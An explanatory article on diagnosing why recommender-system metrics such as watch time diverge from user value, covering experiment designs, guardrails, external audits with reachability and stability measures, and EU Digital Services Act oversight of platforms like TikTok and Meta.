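| Quality to engagement | 0 | −1.67 |

Under engagement ranking, every item in the pool has zero utility, so no reordering can help the few users in the test. In the last row, the pool contains no clickbait yet, so the most engaging item is also the best one, and engagement ranking looks harmless until creators respond to it. Real pools are more varied, and a real test would usually detect something, but it would still measure only the effect of reordering existing items.

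Clementson (2026) applies this reasoning to research on politics in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. He argues that people who post learn from ranking which content spreads, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. Trials on individuals could then show little or no effect even if the information supply as a whole were seriously harmed. That is possible, but the trials themselves can't confirm it.

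Tests on viewers can detect one way a recommender changes the pool of items, because viewers also post. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from people and found that those people's own posts became less toxic. This is a measured effect on supply, though it came from what people saw rather than from what the ranking rewarded.

To measure how creators respond to rewards, an experiment has to change what they experience. One design randomises creators instead of viewers. The app stops rewarding video length for half of the cooks, across their whole audience, and after some months raters who don't know which group each cook was in judge the new videos. View counts would be a poor measure because they reflect the new ranking as well as the new videos.

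This design is weak because both groups compete for the same viewers. If a boost gives half the cooks 10% more views and viewers' total time stays the same, the other half lose about 10%. The boosted cooks might then work harder and the others might give up. But if every cook got the boost, nobody's views would change, so the test would show a difference in effort that a launch wouldn't produce.

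Assigning whole communities reduces both this problem and the influence of friends on each other's feeds. The app could use the new ranking for all creators and viewers in some languages and keep the old one in others. This test would most closely resemble a full launch. But with 20 languages there are only 20 units to compare, and one country's election could affect the result more than the new ranking does.

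Researchers can also change the feedback people get for posting without changing the ranking. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, argue that users quickly learn from likes to share whatever grabs attention, accurate or not. In their research, adding a reward for accuracy reduced misinformation while keeping users engaged. This approach isolates what people learn from feedback, but it leaves out the extra reach that a platform's ranking would give to whatever they learned to post.

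A cheaper test is to pay a random group of creators for a few months according to the score they would get under the new formula, while leaving their viewers' feeds unchanged. If cooks in that group start padding their recipes, the team will know before the launch.

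## Finding the step that failed and keeping it repaired

When a team's metric rises while the value behind it stays flat or falls, any of the four steps in the chain could have failed. The repair depends on which step failed, so the team should test each one before changing anything.

| Step | Sign of failure | Test | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a metric | The metric and the value disagree even for items that no ranking picked | Show some items at random and compare the metric with an independent measure of the value | Redefine the metric, or add a measure of what it misses |
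| Selecting items | Predictions are about right for random items but too high for top-ranked ones | Compare predicted and measured value in both groups | Train the ranking on ratings of top-ranked items, or limit the credit for extreme scores |
| Engaging | People value what they engaged with little more than what they skipped | Ask users about both kinds of item | Give that behaviour less weight, remove defaults that produce it, or add survey answers |
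| Shaping outcomes | Users rate items well but are worse off after months | Compare users with a long-running holdout group | Limit the harmful pattern of use, or find a better surrogate for the outcome |

The first two tests require the app to fill a few places in the feed with items picked at random from everything eligible. Otherwise the team gets ratings only for items that already rank highly. The team should also check that the fall in value is real, since a reworded question or a change in who replies can produce a false drop.

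### Two cases with the same symptoms

Suppose the video app gives a random half of its users a new ranking, and their watch time rises by 5%. (The numbers in these two cases are invented.) The next day, the app asks some users whether they are glad it showed them a particular video from their feed. Under the old ranking, 62% say yes, compared with 58% under the new one. With 2,000 answers in each group, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than three points.

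The table shows the test results for this case and for a second case, where the same two changes have a different cause. The team predicts the share of glad users from a video's predicted watch time, using a straight line it fitted to random videos before the launch.

| Test | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Metric: share glad to have seen a random video, for the least-watched, middle and most-watched thirds | 25%, 40%, 55% | 36%, 42%, 42% |
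| Selection: predicted and measured share for random videos | 40% and 40% | 50% and 40% |
| Selection: predicted and measured share for top-ranked videos | 72% and 58% | 68% and 58% |
| Engagement: share for random videos that users watched and skipped | 55% and 25% | 42% and 34% |
| Outcomes: sleep, compared with the holdout group | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

In the first case, only the selection test fails. Predictions are right on average for random videos but 14 points too high for the top-ranked ones. Among the top-ranked videos with the worst user responses, the team finds many that keep postponing a promised answer. These make up 1% of the catalogue, so they hardly affect the random sample, but they fill 9% of the old feed and 20% of the new one. Users are glad to have seen 30% of them and 65% of everything else. This explains the new feed's satisfaction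 figure of 58%, since 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 65 = 58.

The team has people rate top-ranked videos and trains the ranking on their answers. The postponing videos fall to 5% of the feed, satisfaction rises to 63%, and watch time loses three of the five points it had gained. Dropping watch time altogether would have discarded a measure that works for nearly the whole catalogue. The holdout result is the least certain of the four, because a few weeks of a new ranking would hardly affect anyone's sleep.

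In the second case, the new version also plays each video automatically. Predictions are ten points too high for random videos as well as top-ranked ones, and the ranking can't have caused an error in videos it didn't pick. Users are only eight points gladder about what they watched than about what they skipped, compared with 30 points in the first case. The metric test also gives a poor result, because the metric counts watching and autoplay has made watching a poor sign of choice. If the only fault were in how the app counted minutes, for example by favouring long videos, users would still be much gladder about what they had watched than about what they had skipped.

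Suppose the team mistakes this for a selection problem and retrains the ranking on more data. The ranking's forecasts of watch time improve and watch time rises by another 1%, but satisfaction falls to 57% because the software gets better at finding videos that people leave running. The right repair is to turn autoplay off or stop counting the minutes it produces. To confirm the diagnosis, the team can turn autoplay off for a random group and check whether the difference between watched and skipped videos returns to about 30 points.

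### When a holdout withholds protection

A long-running holdout can harm the people in it if it withholds a safety measure. In 2021 TikTok began withholding a new safety feature from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to test whether the feature reduced time on the app. Carville and Mekelburg (2026), in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*, attribute these details to a confidential company document. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes the feature as a set of changes to the algorithm meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. TikTok's review found that 73% of the more than 7,500 videos he viewed in his last two weeks had themes of sadness or personal struggle.

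This doesn't establish that the feature would have saved him. TikTok says it tests new features as most companies do, and denies that its tests make the platform less safe for people who keep the original version. But a company can limit the risk of a holdout by excluding children, measuring harm as well as time spent, and deciding in advance what result would lead it to end the test and give everyone the protection.

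### Keeping the repair

A team can undo a repair without meaning to. For example, another team at the video app might introduce longer previews that raise watch time but also bring back the postponing videos. Stray and colleagues describe how companies guard against this by testing a change on past data, then on a small group of users, and then releasing it gradually. Afterwards, the companies review later changes from any team, often using a guardrail, which limits how far a change may worsen a protected metric.

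Small losses can add up even if every change stays within the guardrail. Suppose each launch may lower satisfaction by at most 0.2 points. Twenty launches at that limit would take it from 62% to 58%, which is the drop the team set out to reverse. The team therefore also needs a limit on the total loss, measured against a holdout group.

A guardrail is also weak if a change passes whenever the test finds no significant fall, because a small test will miss most falls. Under a stricter rule, a change passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above the limit. But measuring a difference in satisfaction to within 0.2 points takes about 460,000 answers per group, so if 2% of people reply, the app would have to ask 23 million times in each group. A more practical guardrail uses predicted survey answers, which are available for every view.

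As with any survey model, the team has to keep checking those predictions against fresh answers to catch drift. Stray and colleagues also describe continually monitoring for software faults and changes in users' behaviour. The video app could repeat the selection test every month and investigate whenever predictions for top-ranked videos are more than five points too high. If paid raters label new videos for the model, they should also re-rate a fixed set of old ones. Lower ratings for the old set would suggest that the raters had become stricter, which could also explain lower ratings for the new videos.

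Stray and colleagues say that when a guardrail conflicts with revenue, staff have to negotiate whether a gain in one metric justifies a loss in another. Jürgen Ziegler, a speaker at a 2024 seminar, called weighing such results an unresolved problem, as Bauer, Said and Zangerle report in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*. He expected the company to make the final decision, ideally in agreement with the others affected.

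Suppose a change would raise revenue by 2% but lower satisfaction by 0.5 points, more than the guardrail allows. The team can reject it, look for a version that keeps most of the revenue, or ask for an exception. Exceptions are easier to control if someone outside the revenue team has to approve them, each one has an end date, and the company records the reasons. The records also show how much the company values satisfaction. If it accepts this change, it values half a point at less than 2% of revenue. If it later refuses a half-point gain because it would cost 1% of revenue, it values half a point at less than 1%.

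### Testing a feed from outside

Outsiders can't run most of these tests, but they can study how a feed responds to what people do. Looking at the feed alone can mislead them. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, point out that recommendations depend on a user's own history and other people's data as well as the algorithm. If someone sees only dog videos, the algorithm may have given her no way out, or she may ignore everything else. The researchers therefore ask what she would have seen if she or others had behaved differently, and propose two measures:

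- **Reachability** is the highest probability of being recommended a particular item that a user can achieve by changing a limited number of her own ratings. A job seeker who changes her searches and profile but still can't get the platform to recommend jobs in a new field has low reachability for those jobs.
- **Stability** is how little a user's recommendations change when other people change their behaviour. If stability is low, a small organised group can influence what strangers see.

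*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends both measures over several rounds of recommendations. The past version measures how a user's feed would differ now if she had rated earlier items differently. The future version measures how far she can change her feed from now on. Someone who has only rated cat videos highly might have a narrow feed because of her own choices. But if she switches to dog videos and the feed stays full of cats, she lacks control over it.

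The researchers tested the measures on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They expressed gains in reachability as "lift":

lift = highest achievable probability of the recommendation / original probability

Some lifts were around 1,000 when the recommender nearly always chose the films with the highest scores, but most were barely above 1 when it chose more randomly. The less random recommender was also more stable on average. These results come from the paper's detailed findings because its summaries contradict each other on randomness. Allowing changes over five rounds instead of one increased users' influence over their own recommendations, but also other people's influence over them.

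A lift of 1,000 can mean that a film's chance rises only from one in a million to one in a thousand, so an auditor should also report the probabilities. Reachability also assumes that the user makes the best possible changes, which few people would know how to do. Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging over random changes instead. Neither measure shows whether the recommendations are good, so an auditor would still need to survey users.

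An auditor with access to the system's internal calculations can find the most effective changes efficiently. When Sharma and colleagues instead only submitted altered ratings and observed the results, they found smaller gains in reachability but got the same answers for stability. On a live platform, outsiders can't rewrite someone's history and retrain the system, but they can approximate future reachability with pairs of test accounts. Both accounts watch the same sad videos for a week, and then one taps "not interested" on every sad video. If their feeds are still alike a week later, the button gives users little control.

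### What European law adds

In preliminary findings from November 2026, the European Commission reported a failure of this kind at TikTok. Tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while, and refreshing the feed helped only briefly, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). Investigators used internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and other experts. They said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

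The Commission was enforcing the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population use each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must assess "systemic risks" from their services, including their algorithms, and act to reduce those risks. They must undergo independent audits, offer a recommender that doesn't use profiling, and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services subject to the strictest rules.

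The published risk reports and audits are of limited use for diagnosis. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) note that companies had not published all of this year's documents by 1 December. They also say that the documents assess companies against the risks listed in the Act and don't address whether users are safe. Auditors sometimes disagree with a company. For example, Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but the company still refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

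A company can identify a risk without fixing it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk from scam advertisements that stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram. That finding, from 3 December, is preliminary.

Researchers could measure the combined effect of removing personalisation by paying a random group of volunteers to use the feed without profiling. In September 2026 the EU's data protection board said that platforms should present this feed on equal terms with the profiled one and stop collecting data to profile users while it is on (EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026)).

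Researchers who need internal data can apply to a national regulator under rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires them to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is established normally has 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform may then ask for changes, and a dispute can go to mediation for up to 40 more working days. A platform can't refuse on the basis of commercial interests alone.

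The regulation's examples of data include what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalise their feeds, and the results of A/B tests. A researcher could use these to repeat much of a company's own diagnosis. But the law doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, predefined datasets. Researchers have also lost older sources. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free research access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

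| Step | What outsiders can do without internal data | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a metric | Compare volunteers' recorded behaviour with their survey answers | The full metric, unless the company publishes it, and the results that decided each launch |
| Selecting items | Use test accounts, or compare profiled and unprofiled feeds | Candidates that the ranking rejected, and their scores |
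| Engaging | Ask volunteers about posts they engaged with and posts they skipped | Viewing times in phone apps, and the answers to the company's own surveys |
| Shaping outcomes | Pay people to switch feeds or leave the platform | Long-running holdout groups |

Outsiders also can't tell whether the people they study are in one of the company's own tests. New York alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, non-working versions of tools such as one for resetting their recommendations (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). If so, a researcher who recruited some of those users could have concluded that the real tool was useless.

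Researchers with legal access to a company's data still can't get results the company never collected. The regulation lets a platform ask to change a data request on the grounds that the data doesn't exist. If a company has never shown users random items and asked about them, researchers can't get the comparison needed to tell a bad metric from a bad selection.
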